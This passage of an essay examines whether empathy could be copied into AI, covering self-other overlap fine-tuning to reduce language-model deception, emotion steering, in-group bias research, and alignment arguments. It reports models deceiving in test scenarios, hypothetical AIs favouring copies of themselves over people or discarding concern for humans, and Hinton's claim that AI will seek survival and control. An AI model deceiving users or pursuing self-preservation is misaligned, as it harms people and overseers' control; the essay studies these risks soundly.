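The last column averages five training runs, each tested on 250 questions with rooms and objects that were not in the training prompts. Scores on a general test of ability stayed the same for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the two larger models. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up post, summarises the same results. The NeurIPS website's abstract for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. Mistral's improvement was large in both versions, but its initial rate of deception seems to depend on details of the test.

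The effect carried over to some new situations. Changing the burglar's name to Oliver or rewording the question made little difference to the two larger models, which gave deceptive answers about 10% and 1% of the time on average across seven such variations. In a story about a treasure hunt, both went from almost always deceiving Bob to never doing so. Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time, down from 100%.

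It is much less clear that any of these models came to care about Bob. If you want to steal a vase and have to suggest a room to yourself, you suggest the room with the vase. A model trained on these pairs to process the question about Bob in the same way will tend to send Bob to the vase too. That answer is honest, but a model that had confused Bob with itself would also give it. The answer also helps a burglar, which makes it an odd place to look for concern.

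A better test would use a case where Bob and the model need different things. For example, if Peter asks for a sandwich, an AI that treated him as itself might make one and keep it.

Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated some of this worry. In another test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. This shows that the models can still tell Bob's beliefs from their own, but it doesn't test whether they can act on what Bob wants when his aims differ from theirs. The researchers say they limited the damage by adjusting a single layer and using prompts specific to the task. They expect future training to include a penalty for losing useful abilities.

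The results for Gemma also raise a doubt about whether overlap caused the honesty. The researchers first measured overlap in one type of layer throughout the network. It didn't change for Gemma, although the model's deceptive answers fell by more than 90 percentage points. They then measured the attention layers and found more overlap, with the distance falling from 11 to about 7.7. The attention layers may well be the better place to look, since the training acted on attention, but a measure chosen after another has failed is weaker evidence. A useful test would be to train Gemma to respond similarly to two sentences that have nothing to do with self and others, and see whether that also made it honest.

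They also tried the method on simulated agents without language. Only the blue agent receives information about which of two landmarks is the goal, and the red agent follows the blue one. The researchers first trained the blue agent with a reward for luring the red one to the fake landmark, where it gets trapped. Overlap training then made the blue agent behave much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it still received the reward for deception.

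This looks less like kindness once we know what "self" and "other" meant in the experiment. The "self" activations came from a scene with the red agent out of view, and the "other" activations from the same scene with the red agent in view. So the training pushed the blue agent to respond the same way whether or not anyone else was there. An agent that ignores the red agent won't lure it into a trap or warn it about one.

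The same point applies to using overlap to detect deception. With enough episodes, the average overlap correctly separated honest from deceptive blue agents every time. But a deceptive blue agent has to react to the red agent, while the honest one in this experiment could go straight to the goal. An agent that made an effort to help would also have to react to the red agent, so it might look deceptive on this measure.

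Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and they want to test the method on models that hide their intentions over a long period. They also consider whether a model might deceive itself, and reply that false beliefs may hurt its performance. That seems right for beliefs the model uses often, but a convenient false belief about one burglar might have little effect on its performance.

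The paper's most interesting proposal for future work is to increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's. This is closer to concern for others than anything in the burglar experiment, because it is about what people want. But it would also make the confusion between self and other more dangerous, since an AI could attribute its own preferences to us.

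### Emotion inside language models

A chatbot can tell Peter that it is sorry about his back without having any motive to help him. It has learned from a great deal of human text in which people respond to bad news that way, and people may prefer a chatbot that sounds warm. This is displayed empathy, the sort of performance that Christov-Moore and colleagues complain work on artificial empathy has concentrated on.

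Looking inside a model can tell us more than reading its replies. Carauleanu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models such as Mistral internally represent their own beliefs and other people's, which is part of cognitive empathy. A model would need something like this to comfort someone, but also to deceive someone.

Researchers have also begun to study whether representations of emotion change what models do. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes two methods. In one, emotion prompting, researchers add emotional language to what the model reads. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) uses this method to study how models behave on standard tasks when users express their own emotions. It describes the causal mechanisms as underexplored, and prompting alone can't reveal much about them. A model might answer an anxious user differently because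 it represents the anxiety, or because certain words tend to go with certain answers in its training text.

Emotion steering is more direct because researchers change the model's activations themselves. A common way to do this is to record the activations while the model reads sad sentences and again while it reads neutral ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*, that roughly corresponds to sadness. The researchers then add some of it while the model is working:

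new activation = old activation + *s* × *v*

where *s* sets the strength. If the output changes, the change in activations caused it. According to *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, earlier studies used steering to strengthen emotion-related representations and give a model's output a strongly emotional character.

So these representations do affect what models produce. But steering a model to write sadly changes the emotion it displays, and that sadness needn't be about anyone. Both 2026 papers are about how emotion affects a model's behaviour or performance, not whether the model does more for someone who is suffering.

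An experiment on motivation could steer the model's representation of *the user's* distress and test whether this changes work the user wouldn't see. Suppose Peter asks for a schedule for taking his painkillers. Researchers could strengthen the representation of his pain and check whether the model looks more carefully for dangerous interactions between the drugs, even when nobody will read its reasoning. If only the tone of the reply changed, the representation would be affecting only how concerned the model sounds. More careful checking would be better evidence of something like concern, although the model might have learned the habit from human text, in which people tend to take more care when someone is in pain.

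## Why does human empathy favour kin and the in-group?

In Byrnes's account, sympathy depends heavily on whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, and he hasn't worked out what decides this. Research on groups offers some clues. People tend to feel more for relatives and for their in-group, the people they see as belonging with them, than for an out-group, and they sometimes enjoy an out-group's suffering.

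### Football fans and needles

In 2010, Grit Hein and her colleagues had football fans watch a fan of either their own team or a rival team in pain. Participants could reduce the other fan's pain by taking some of it themselves. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, a later study, summarises the results. The left anterior insula was more active when a fan of the participant's own team suffered, and this activity was associated with a greater willingness to share that fan's pain than a rival's.

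When a rival suffered, the ventral striatum became more active instead. This is roughly where the women in Harbaugh's experiment responded to a food bank's gains. The more active this area was, and the worse a participant thought of the rival, the less likely he was to help. This makes it more plausible that the fans liked seeing a rival suffer, which the location alone wouldn't show.

Xu and colleagues had found a bias between ethnic groups a year earlier. They showed Chinese and white participants video clips of a needle pricking a face or a cotton swab touching it. According to the review *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, the needle produced more activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate when the face belonged to the participant's own group. The researchers detected no increase in the cingulate for faces of the other group.

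The neuroscientist Martha Farah asked in the Society for Neuroscience's *Imaging Study Shows Decrease in Empathic Responses to Outsiders* (2009) whether people were responding to race itself or to some more general similarity to themselves.

Physical resemblance can't fully explain why empathy favours the in-group. Alessio Avenanti's group found that people reacted to a needle entering a hand coloured violet, but reacted much less when it entered the hand of someone of another race. A violet hand looks less like one's own than any real person's hand does, but people haven't grown up with stereotypes about violet people.

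It also takes very little to create an in-group. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, participants placed on arbitrary teams rated themselves as more similar to their own team (3.05 on average) than to the other one (2.50). *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2018) found that this kind of grouping altered the racial bias in people's brain responses. If an arbitrary team can change how someone responds to a face, race is probably one of several cues people use to judge who is on their side.

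### A small gap that predicts behaviour

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) measured how much more 84 Americans felt for their own group, which brain scans don't show. The researchers told participants that they would join an English-speaking team in a problem-solving contest against Arabic speakers. Participants first read about things that had supposedly happened to eight people on each team, such as Beth from North Dakota or Salma from Egypt coming down with a serious illness. The researchers counted people as empathetic if they felt good about the good events and bad about the bad ones.

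The average score was 80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs, a small difference, though some participants may have understated it out of politeness. The same people also showed how strongly they identified with each group by moving a circle representing themselves closer to or further from a circle representing the group. These scores differed much more, at 87.6 for Americans and 44.3 for Arabs.

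The gap in empathy was small, but participants with a larger gap did less for the out-group on three measures. After the contest, all participants could solve up to 20 extra puzzles, and each correct answer earned ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas Arabs should get. They also divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. The weakest correlation was about 0.24, so the gap accounted for about 6% of the variation between people on that measure.

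Bruneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. In all three samples, people with more empathy for the out-group treated it better, and people with more empathy for their *own* group treated the out-group worse. Both effects remained after the researchers accounted for people's general level of compassion.

This suggests that making someone more empathetic needn't make them kinder to outsiders. Suppose the two effects are equally strong, and one man scores 90 for empathy towards his own group and 60 towards another, while a second man scores 50 for both. The first has more empathy for both groups, but we would expect the second to treat outsiders better. Bruneau and colleagues also cite interviews with people who had carried out or attempted extreme violence against another group, and who felt a great deal of empathy for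 their own community.

People who feel more empathy for their in-group also tend to feel more for the out-group, and the figures for the American sample imply a correlation of about 0.7. The harmful effect of in-group empathy appears when we compare people with equal empathy for the out-group, so Anna's love for her family need not make her callous towards strangers. General empathy may also help in some cases. In *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members*, xenophobia reduced compassion less in people who were more empathetic overall.

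### Rivals

Feeling a bit less for Salma than for Beth is very different from enjoying Salma's illness. In the formula for Byrnes's circuit, feeling less for her requires only a smaller *f*, while enjoying her illness requires a negative *f*.

Competition seems to strongly affect which of these happens. *Empathy During Crises*, a paper on attitudes to refugees, cites research by Mina Cikara and others in which competition turned weaker empathy into "counter-empathy", meaning pleasure at others' pain and pain at their pleasure. In a 2011 study by Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske, fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees watched baseball plays in a scanner. Their ventral striatum responded when the rival team failed, even when it was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response said they were more likely to harm a rival fan, though people who say this in a survey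 may never do it.

Baseball rivalries come with decades of grievances, so they can't show whether people need a history of rivalry to favour their own group. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding the Gap*, therefore created new competing groups, about which there were no stereotypes. Participants still reported more empathy for their own group.

Empathy also depends on what people think someone deserves. *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* describes earlier experiments in which the brain's response to a person's pain was weaker if that person had played unfairly in an economic game, or was being well paid to suffer. Similar judgements may explain some bias against out-groups. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, a study of American politics, attributes differences in empathy between political groups to moral judgement. If Anna feels little for a supporter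 of the other party because she thinks he is a bad person, meeting more such supporters will increase her empathy only if it changes that opinion.

### Which strangers does a rat set free?

Researchers can control who a rat grows up with, which they can't do with human babies. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a white rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a plastic tube, whose door opened only from the outside. If the free rat hadn't opened the door within 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway. The sessions ran for an hour a day for 12 days, and the researchers counted a rat as an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

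All the free rats belonged to a white strain called Sprague-Dawley. The trapped rats were either from the same strain or from the black-and-white Long-Evans strain.

| What the free white rat had experienced | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with this white rat | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a different white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Had never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
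| Lived with this black-and-white rat | Black-and-white cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with a different black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up among black-and-white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up among black-and-white rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

The first three rows look like an inborn preference for the rat's own kind. White rats freed white strangers as readily as cagemates, even though the stranger changed every day, but mostly left black-and-white strangers in the tube.

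The other rows count against this interpretation. White rats that had shared a cage with one black-and-white rat for about two weeks usually freed black-and-white strangers. For the last two rows, the researchers moved newborn white pups into black-and-white litters. When these pups grew up, most of those tested with black-and-white strangers freed them, but only one of the eight tested with white strangers did. That rat was also the only pup in its group to have been with another white pup after its eyes opened.

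Across all the rows, 34 of 47 rats freed a trapped rat of a familiar strain, and 5 of 24 freed one of an unfamiliar strain. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The fostering result is less certain. The fostered rats were more anxious than the others, which could have stopped some from opening the door, so the fairest comparison is between the two fostered groups. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a probability of 0.04 for a difference like this arising by chance. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.12.

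It is also unclear whether the rats were showing anything like compassion. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* describes an experiment by Silberberg and colleagues in which opening the door released the trapped rat into a separate area. Free rats took much longer to open the door than when doing so gave them company. Ben-Ami Bartal's group had found that rats kept opening the door in a similar setup, but those rats had already learned to open it. More recently, *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* questioned whether the trapped rats were suffering at all. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*, which used an adapted version of the task, found only "suggestive evidence" that rats respond to a cagemate's distress.

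If the free rats simply wanted company, the experiment still shows that they learned which rats to seek it from. But those may not be the same rats they feel concern for.

In every condition, the rats seem to have generalised from the rats they had lived with to others of the same kind. They did not learn to treat all rats alike, but they apparently had no inborn rule about which kind to favour. Someone who copied a drive like this into an AI would therefore have to decide whom the AI met first.

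### Does oxytocin draw the line?

Some of the boldest claims about this boundary concern oxytocin, the hormone that mice needed to tend their unconscious companions. Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues had people take it as a nasal spray before playing economic games. According to *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*, those people trusted and cooperated with their own group more, and showed more defensive aggression towards a competing group. In other experiments, oxytocin made people more ethnocentric, mainly because they favoured their own group more, and much less because they treated outsiders worse.

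*Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a review, argues that oxytocin makes individuals care more about their in-group's interests without changing how much they care about the out-group's. In one experiment, Dutch people who took an oxytocin spray liked other Dutch people more, but their feelings about groups such as the Germans didn't change.

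Other findings suggest that oxytocin doesn't always increase in-group bias. The paper on national flags also cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for an out-group's pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they weren't competing. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, the body's own oxytocin had the opposite effect to what De Dreu's work would suggest. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* offers initial evidence that oxytocin makes people more trusting after an out-group accepts them and more upset after an out-group rejects them.

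Oxytocin might do all these things if it makes people pay more attention to social cues, whether friendly or hostile. But a theory that allows for effects in either direction is difficult to refute, and small studies of oxytocin have a poor record. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that by 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the famous claim that oxytocin makes people more trusting. The senior scientist behind the original study then helped to run a large preregistered replication, which concluded in 2020 that the general claim "can no longer be endorsed". Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, had already failed twice to repeat a dramatic result from their own trust test, in which participants decide how securely to close an envelope containing private information.

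These failures concern trust rather than group bias, so they don't refute De Dreu's findings. But his experiments also relied on nasal sprays and economic games, and they need the same kind of large preregistered test. For now, the oxytocin research is weak evidence that love of one's own group and hostility to others share a chemical basis.

### Why would the bias have evolved?

Empathy may favour kin and the in-group without any hostility towards outsiders. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection can favour helping relatives, but an animal can't directly check how closely it is related to its companions. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that social animals usually live with their relatives, so an animal that favours familiar companions will mostly favour kin too. Familiarity stops being a good guide to kinship when pups are moved and raised with non-relatives.

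This explains well why people would feel less for strangers, but it doesn't explain why they would enjoy a stranger's pain. Some researchers look to war to explain that. Darwin suggested that groups whose members helped one another would have won more wars, so conflict may have favoured altruism. The modern hypothesis, which *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces back to him, is that "in-group love" and "out-group hate" evolved together.

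Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated the idea in 2007. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* explains that their agents have two independent preferences. Altruists contribute to things that benefit the whole group, though doing so leaves them worse off. Parochial agents avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke damaging conflicts with them.

Altruism or parochialism alone seems likely to die out. Altruists do worse than neighbours who enjoy the benefits without contributing, and parochial agents miss out on peaceful exchange and get into dangerous fights. But a group with many members who are both altruistic and parochial will start wars and tend to win them. Choi and Bowles found that the two traits could have spread together, but not separately, in conditions they considered likely for early humans.

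Conquest can reverse the altruists' losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of 100 has 80 altruists and a neighbouring group of 100 has 20. Each altruist leaves 0.9 descendants on average, and everyone else leaves 1. After a generation of peace, altruists fall from 50% of the combined population to about 47%. If the first group instead conquers the second and fills the conquered land with the same mix of people as its own, altruists rise to about 78%.

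Such a model has to assume that groups differ in how altruistic they are and stay different despite migration and marriage between them. In the example, if both groups had started with 50 altruists, the conquest would have changed nothing. The model also has to assume that wars happen often enough to outweigh the altruists' steady losses within their own groups, and that the losing group disappears. *Cooperation and conflict*, a paper on field experiments in Northern Ireland, describes the mechanism in these models as "group extinction through conquest and assimilation".

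A simulation shows that something could have happened, so researchers have looked for evidence that it did. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, also about Northern Ireland, derives the prediction that during a conflict, people who are more altruistic towards their own group should be less so towards the other. Bruneau's results fit this quite well. But according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, the evidence that altruism and hostility occur together is mixed, in both small and industrialised societies. Part of the problem is that the models concern behaviour that reduces an agent's lifetime reproduction, which giving up a little money in an experiment may not do.

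*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews signs that chimpanzees cooperate and stick together more when another group threatens them. If so, the link between solidarity and conflict may be older than human warfare. But it remains unclear how parochial altruism evolved, according to the same review.

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism and parochialism are separate traits by assumption, so we can't learn from it whether they are separate in the brain. A programmer who wanted to copy human kindness without the spite would need to know whether they are.

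### Moving the boundary

In several experiments, a brief intervention reduced the bias. In *Minding the Gap*, participants who read short descriptions of individuals on both teams showed a smaller gap in empathy. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review, describes experiments by Sheng and Han in which Chinese participants' brains at first showed a stronger electrical response to pain on Asian faces than on white ones. The response to people of other races increased when participants attended to what those people felt, or when the researchers put those people on the participants' team.

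Receiving help from an out-group member may increase empathy for others in that group. In a 2016 study, Hein and colleagues had a stranger make a sacrifice to spare each participant pain. For some participants, the stranger came from an out-group. This unexpected help produced a prediction error in the anterior insula. Participants with a stronger prediction error later showed a larger increase in empathy for a different member of the same out-group.

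It makes sense that help from an enemy would be especially informative. But this kind of learning presumably works in the other direction, so an unexpected injury from one member of an out-group could make Anna colder towards the rest. She also learns less over time from people who are reliably kind, because each kindness surprises her less than the last.

Longer contact may have a larger effect. Chinese people who had lived for years in Western countries responded about equally to Asian and white people in pain. However, people who choose to live abroad may already be more open to foreigners before they leave.

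The rat experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the cagemates. After sharing a cage with a black-and-white rat, the white rats spent at least a week back among their own strain before the tests began, so the effect lasted at least that long. Meeting unfamiliar black-and-white rats only in the arena, for an hour a day over 12 days, wasn't enough to turn white rats into openers. The rats that changed had eaten and slept beside a rat of the other strain, with as much food as they wanted, so they had no need to compete for it.

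Human groups rarely meet on such good terms. According to the study of xenophobia, it is unclear whether attempts to make people take an out-group's perspective have lasting effects. A description that makes Anna care about Salma today may have little influence next month, particularly if their countries have started fighting by then.

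## Would an AI's circle of concern include people?

In the experiments on groups, humans judged other humans and rats freed other rats, but an AI that copied our social instincts would not belong to our species. If part of the human drive amounts to "care about those who are like me", then in an AI "me" would mean the AI. The rule that makes one person care about another might then make the AI care about other AIs.

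This question is the transfer problem. Programmers could try to copy the targets of human concern, so that the AI cares about people as Anna does. Or they could copy the rule that determines those targets, and then the AI would care about whatever has the same relation to it that other people have to Anna. How much the results would differ depends on what triggers concern.

### What makes someone one of us?

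Similarity might be the trigger, or cues such as faces and voices, or a history of living together. In human life these usually coincide. Anna's sister resembles her, has a human face and grew up in the same house. For an AI they would come apart:

| Possible trigger | Whom it picks out for Anna | Whom it might pick out for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to oneself | People, especially those like her | Other AIs, especially copies of itself |
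| Faces, voices and other cues | People and some animals | Whatever its detectors respond to |
| Living together | Family, friends and pets | Whoever it trained and worked with |

Similarity would be the worst of these for people. If concern comes from an overlap between a learner's ideas of itself and of others, as Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an AI's concern would go mainly to other AIs, since nothing is more like an AI than a copy of it. There might be a million such copies. If, to use invented numbers, an AI counted harm to a copy as 0.9 of the same harm to itself, and harm to a human as 0.3, it would let two people come to harm (0.6) to spare even one copy (0.9).

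How similar people seemed to an AI would depend on how they had built it. A commenter in *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* remarks that a tiger or a grizzly bear is far more like us than we have prior reason to expect an AI to be, and that any AI that resembles us does so because we shaped it. Chatbots learn from human writing, so they may describe their own situation in human terms. But it also matters which traits we share. An AI that shares Peter's vocabulary but has nothing that works like pain might find his back pain harder to relate to than another AI's shortage of memory.

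Cues work differently because they aren't defined in relation to the animal that responds to them. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's open beak and begging calls trigger feeding, even though the chick isn't a warbler. Byrnes's theory relies on inborn detectors of this kind, so on his account programmers can avoid much of the transfer problem by building detectors that respond to humans. The drawback, as with the cuckoo, is that anything able to produce the cue gets the care.

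If concern for others depends on living with them, as it seemed to for the rats, designers could influence whom an AI cares about by choosing its companions. But people talk slowly, and an AI that worked in a team of AIs might exchange thousands of messages with them for each one it got from a person, so its main companions would be the other AIs. Even an AI raised among people, say a dozen engineers, might care mainly about people who resembled those engineers.

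### How people treat other species

Animals are the nearest thing we have to a test, because they are much less like us than any human stranger is.

Pets give some reason to hope that it would. People pay for a dog's operations and grieve when it dies, although the dog lives largely by smell and knows nothing about their work. So human concern can extend to another species without much similarity. We can't tell from pets whether cues such as an appealing face matter more than a shared life, because dogs offer both. But most people who care about elephants have never met one, which is some evidence that concern doesn't require a shared life.

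Children seem to put less weight on species than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving animals. Nearly all the adults would save one person over a hundred dogs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and they often chose several dogs over one person. Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn to give humans such strong priority from those around them.

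The rescues were imaginary, and a six-year-old may not grasp what a death means to a family. But if the conclusion is right, copying human drives might not be enough to make an AI put people first. The drives might produce a general concern for creatures with faces, which people then learn from their culture to rank. An AI could learn the same ranking from human writing, but knowing that people rank themselves above dogs wouldn't by itself make the AI want to do the same.

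Adults also adjust their view of an animal's mind to suit what they want from the animal. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found that people attributed less mind to animals they considered suitable for eating. In another experiment, meat-eaters who expected to eat beef or lamb shortly afterwards attributed less mind to the animal than those who expected to eat fruit. An AI with a similar weakness might come to think that people don't feel very much if it had a use for the land they live on.

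Hinton made a related point at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that we don't consider chickens worthy of rights because we think we are more intelligent than they are. An AI that thought itself more intelligent than people could use the same reasoning to conclude that people aren't worthy of rights.

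*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a more optimistic view from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who finds it plausible that an AI would be at least somewhat nice to us, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. That may be a reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate us for a trivial gain, but it is a poor reason to expect that we would live well. Byrnes remarks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people by and large want animals to do well "when it's costless". Many people who would never hurt a hen still buy the cheapest eggs. Concern that weak would protect us only as long as our welfare didn't conflict with the AI's other goals.

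The comparison with animals is unfair to the copying proposal in one respect, because an AI's designers could adjust what triggers its concern before switching it on, whereas nobody designed people to care about hens. People's treatment of animals is therefore better evidence about what happens if the designers leave those triggers unchanged.

### Missing people and caring for teddy bears

Byrnes worries that designers could set the triggers too narrowly, so that the AI doesn't care about people, or too broadly, so that it puts effort into teddy bears that could have gone to humans.

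In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's real-life example of misplaced care is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help LaMDA, a chatbot he believed was sentient. Byrnes also mentions people who campaign for insect welfare, but he takes no side, because whether they are wasting their time depends on whether insects feel anything. An AI's designers couldn't stay neutral in this way, because they would have to decide whether its detector responds to bees.

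A detector that misses fewer people tends to wrongly accept more things that aren't people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI encounters 100 people and 900 dolls, cartoon characters and chatbots. A lenient detector that accepts 99% of the people and 5% of the others misses only one person, but it wrongly accepts 45 others, so nearly a third of the things it accepts are not people. A stricter detector that accepts 90% of the people and 1% of the others wrongly accepts only nine, but it misses ten people.

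The generous detector could also lead a powerful AI to neglect people, even though being kind to 45 dolls looks much less harmful than missing ten people. If the AI wanted people to be happy and its detector accepted a certain kind of doll, it could manufacture contented dolls by the billion, which would be far easier than making actual people happy.

The detectors in people also respond to charismatic animals. Byrnes would tentatively tune the AI's detectors to respond only to people, and have it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. Hens would then be treated roughly as they are now. Anyone who thinks factory farming is a great wrong will object to building an AI that opposes it only as much as its owners do.

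Computers can now generate convincing faces and voices, so a detector that responds to a talking human face will also respond to an AI that has one. It may miss a person who only types. Byrnes notes that people can fail to see someone as a person when they focus on a deformity instead of the face, and a detector that learned from ordinary faces might make the same mistake.

Even in humans, the detectors settle only the clear cases. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that her friends have started to care. In an example he calls speculative, Byrnes suggests that until some time around 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images set off adults' social instincts in the Near East, and that this is why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues. They might have done this because their religion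 taught them to, without feeling anything for the statues. But if he is right, the same inborn detectors produced very different circles of concern in different cultures, and an AI's circle could shift as well.

Designers might want to prevent that by fixing the AI's idea of who counts, but Byrnes describes a dilemma. Locking in current values rules out moral progress and makes the AI likely to fail when technology changes the world. An AI built by slave owners might have gone on treating slaves as property. One built today might have no sensible view of a person who had replaced half her brain with electronics. But if the designers don't lock anything in, nobody can predict what the AI will eventually want.

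He leans towards leaving values open, partly because human societies already do so, and he trusts a capable AI to use foresight to preserve whatever it cares about. That foresight helps us only if the AI cares about people by then.

### Is sympathy too peculiar to copy?

Some critics doubt that an AI would have anything like sympathy for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He argued that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and come to feel some of what they think their friends and relatives feel. An AI could instead model a person the way an engineer models a bridge, without any part of its own mind taking on that person's state. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't expect the human form of sympathy to arise in an arbitrary AI that maximises some quantity. He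 thought such an AI would treat people as machinery to manipulate.

This is a good argument against expecting sympathy to arise by itself, but a weaker one against a plan to install it. It still suggests that an AI could stop using the sympathy it was given. If a separate model of Peter predicts him better than the AI's own feelings do, the AI has a reason to rely on the model. Its reward therefore has to depend on Peter's welfare whichever method it uses to predict him.

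Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, extends the argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Kindness helped our ancestors to form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily read might have done so too. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how much of another person's aims you adopt, how long your patience lasts and how you protect yourself from fakers. A very different mind in which these details were also very different might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.

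Like Millidge, he suspects that people understand others with much the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make empathy unusually easy for us. In an AI, several unrelated parts might serve the functions that pain serves in us. The AI's idea of Peter's pain would then have no single counterpart in the AI to connect to.

In a comment under *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes agrees with much of this and cites it as one reason to adjust human drives before building them into an AI. Another commenter replies that if empathy requires a mind to model others with the circuits it uses for itself, then the AI simply has to be designed that way.

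Engineers can work with design requirements such as I-beams and rivets because they know all of them. Soares's questions about patience and fakers seem like the start of a similar list for kindness, but nobody knows how long the full list is.

In Soares's most relevant example, an AI notices that it is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. Humans are inconsistent in a similar way, since many who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child do little for children dying abroad. Some people who notice this decide to give more to distant strangers, but Soares's AI decides that its concern for the person on camera was a quirk it can do without.

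He grants that the specific story is implausible, but claims more generally that small differences in how a mind resolves its own conflicts can lead to large differences in what it does. The same commenter answers that if an AI already valued altruism and endorsed valuing it, it would avoid resolving a conflict in any way it expected to destroy that value. This seems right, but it leaves a dangerous period in which the AI has some concern for people and hasn't yet endorsed it. The commenter agrees that getting through this period is probably not trivial. Designers could make it safer by training the AI from the start to care about people it knows only from a name or a number, so that it has less inconsistency to resolve.

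### Would an AI mother look after adults?

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, hopes to use an instinct that already makes its owner care about someone different from itself. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. According to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he argued that a smart AI will try to stay alive and gain control, and that people won't be able to keep it submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically. At a later talk in Toronto, covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

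In Tenerife, ABC Color reports, he said that a mother is far more capable than her baby, but the baby's crying can control what she does because her instinct pushes her to attend to it. Adults rarely cry when they want something to stop, and they lack the round heads and big eyes that make babies and kittens appealing. An AI whose instinct depended on these triggers would care about infants and possibly dolls, but less reliably about adults. Programmers could replace the cry with a trigger that adults do produce, such as a spoken objection. But they would then be designing detectors again, and "maternal" would describe the strength of the AI's concern rather than whom it cared about.

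Mothers also care most about their own children, sometimes at the expense of other people's. If the AI's instinct depended on kinship, its children would most naturally be the AIs it helped build, and its devotion to them might lead it to see us as a threat.

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether the maternal instinct exists, because many women don't bond with their baby immediately and research continues to find that mothers often learn this attachment over time. She offers this as an objection to Hinton's proposal, but it might support it. If carers come to love babies partly by looking after them, as fathers and adoptive parents also do, then an AI might come to care about adults by looking after them. The AI would still need drives that made the experience rewarding. Byrnes's rock has no such drives, so no amount of experience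 would make it care about anyone.

Others at the Las Vegas conference disliked the whole idea. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision and a friend of Hinton's, called it the wrong framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AIs than try to instil human values.

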